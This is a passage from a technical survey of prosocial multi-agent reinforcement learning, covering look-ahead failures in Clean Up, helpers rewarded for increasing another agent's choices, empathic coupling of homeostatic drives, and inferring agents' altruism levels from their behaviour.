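The look-ahead failed when each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window around itself. Inequity-averse agents with predicted rewards then earned nothing in Clean Up, although their predictions still had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Agents that saw the true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, but 573 without it. The researchers conclude that the agents misjudged the future when their window showed an unfamiliar part of the map. Benevolent agents that used the advantage method still earned about 1,280.

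An agent using self-reference also cannot detect that another agent has different values. In one test, two of the five agents in Clean Up received a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. The worst-off member of a benevolent group still received 101 when the agents predicted each other's rewards, compared with 1 when they saw the true rewards. But even agents that saw the difference did not act on it, and those that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. The test therefore can't show whether self-reference would mislead an agent that does respond to such differences. If two agents get their rewards from entirely different events, a model of one agent's reward is not useful for predicting the other's.

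### Giving another agent more options

An agent can also try to help without estimating the other's reward at all. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, reward a helper for increasing the choices open to another agent, called the leader. They measure choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
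- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is high when many states are about equally likely.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The idea rests on a theorem that, under certain conditions, optimal agents prefer to keep more options open for most reward functions. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the leader wants more choice, but the guess can be wrong.

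The helper has no task of its own and is judged by the leader's objective reward. In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps. In a second grid, the apple was in a dead end that the leader could reach unaided. With a short look-ahead but a high weight on later steps, the helper blocked the entrance, because the leader has few options in a dead end. A longer look-ahead prevented this. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, opened the door only with a look-ahead of 3 steps, and at that setting it also blocked the dead end.

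In a foraging game in which two agents must stand beside an apple to collect it, the leader earned about as much with the helper as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward, possibly because the leader's choice changes at every step, while being caught is rare. Although the helpers did not need to know the leader's reward, the researchers calculated immediate choice in both games directly from the leader's policy, which an outside observer would have to estimate.

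Immediate choice can also be lowest just when the leader is about to succeed, because a leader with one clearly best move has low entropy in its choice of move. If the helper had goals of its own, its designer would face the problem of scale again and would have to decide how much of the helper's own reward an extra option for the leader is worth.

### Coupling internal states

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, give each agent an energy level to maintain. An agent's drive, D, measures how far it is from its preferred level, and its reward is proportional to the fall in D at each step. They couple two agents by replacing the first agent's drive with

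D = D(own) + w · D(partner), with w = 0.5.

The coefficient w corresponds to the additive weight θ, so this is equivalent to a social weight of 1/3.

In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and can either eat or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and falls from high to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with food:

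| What it observes | What its drive includes | Did it learn to share? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own energy | Its own energy | No |
| Both agents' energy | Its own energy | No |
| Its own energy | Both agents' energy | Yes, often when the partner did not need food |
| Both agents' energy | Both agents' energy | Yes, mainly when the partner needed food |

The pattern was the same in two environments where agents moved around. Seeing a partner's need did not make an agent help when nothing in its reward improved as the partner ate, but agents that already had a reason to help became more efficient when they could see the need. With the drives used in the simplest experiment, feeding a hungry partner lowers the coupled drive by about 1.5 and eating when hungry lowers it by about 2.9, so an agent has more reason to feed itself first if both are hungry.

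Yoshida and Man measured how long both agents survived. An episode ended once either agent had been low on energy for ten steps, so an agent that let its partner starve also ended its own episode. By this measure, coupling benefited the helper too, but only because the designers tied the two agents' survival together.

These agents read their partner's energy directly from the simulator. A later study, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), instead gave each agent a visible "expression", a list of five numbers generated from its energy level. The agent with food learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. In an environment where that agent had to carry food across a row of five squares, agents that observed their partner without any coupling kept both alive for about 350 steps. Coupled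 agents kept both alive for about 2,150 steps, or 2,600 to 2,800 if they also observed the partner's state or expression.

As with self-referenced preferences, this works because the agents are alike. Both used the same fixed rule to turn energy into expressions and had the same preferred energy level, which gave their drives a common scale. Surprisingly, coupled agents with an untrained decoder still both stayed alive for over 1,100 steps on average, and the reason is not yet known.

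### Inferring how much an agent cares

An observer may face the reverse problem of working out from behaviour both what an agent wants for itself and how much it cares about others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* models agent i's subjective reward in a group of n as

r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) · (the sum of the others' objective rewards),

where r_i is its own objective reward and λ_i is its altruism level. For two agents, λ is the additive weight θ, and a negative value represents spite.

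The model assumes that agents know each other's rewards, and that an agent cares equally about everyone it meets. Each agent's own reward can depend only on the state and its own action. The theory also assumes that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each responds to the others' behaviour and chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

Behaviour in a single group is consistent with too many explanations. If agent 1 opens a gate for agent 2, it may be counting agent 2's reward, or it may get its own reward from opening gates. Even an observer who knows every λ can't fully determine the agents' own rewards, because potential-based shaping can change those rewards without changing the equilibrium.

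Watching agent 1 with a different partner can separate these explanations. If agent 3 has no use for an open gate and agent 1 stops opening it, a liking for open gates no longer explains agent 1's behavior well. The paper proves that observing every agent in two different groups can identify each λ exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. This holds if and only if changing partners alters the consequences of the agent's actions enough, a requirement expressed as a condition on the rank of a matrix. If there is one more agent than a group needs, three groups can be enough.

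The common scale also depends on assuming that all agents choose better actions equally consistently when the same amount of reward is at stake. More consistent choices then indicate larger rewards. If agent 2 were simply more decisive than agent 1, the method would tend to overestimate agent 2's rewards and therefore underestimate how much agent 1 cares about them.

The researchers tested their methods on randomly generated three-player games, scaling the error so that random guessing would average 1. With the same total amount of data, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when the data came from four groups and 0.352 when it came from one. Another method, which assumes an exact equilibrium, depended much less on the extra groups, with an error of 0.040 from four groups and 0.059 from one, but it was less reliable in four-player games.

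The researchers then simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked at a time. After inferring what each chef wanted, they built partners with altruism levels from spiteful to kind. With data from all three pairs of chefs, these partners behaved almost exactly as if they had known the chefs' true rewards. An existing method that learned from only one pair did much worse. As the researchers raised its partner's intended altruism, the chef's objective reward did not improve and sometimes fell, because the partner was trying to increase a reward that the chef did not have. The chefs were simulated agents that followed the assumed model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on people.
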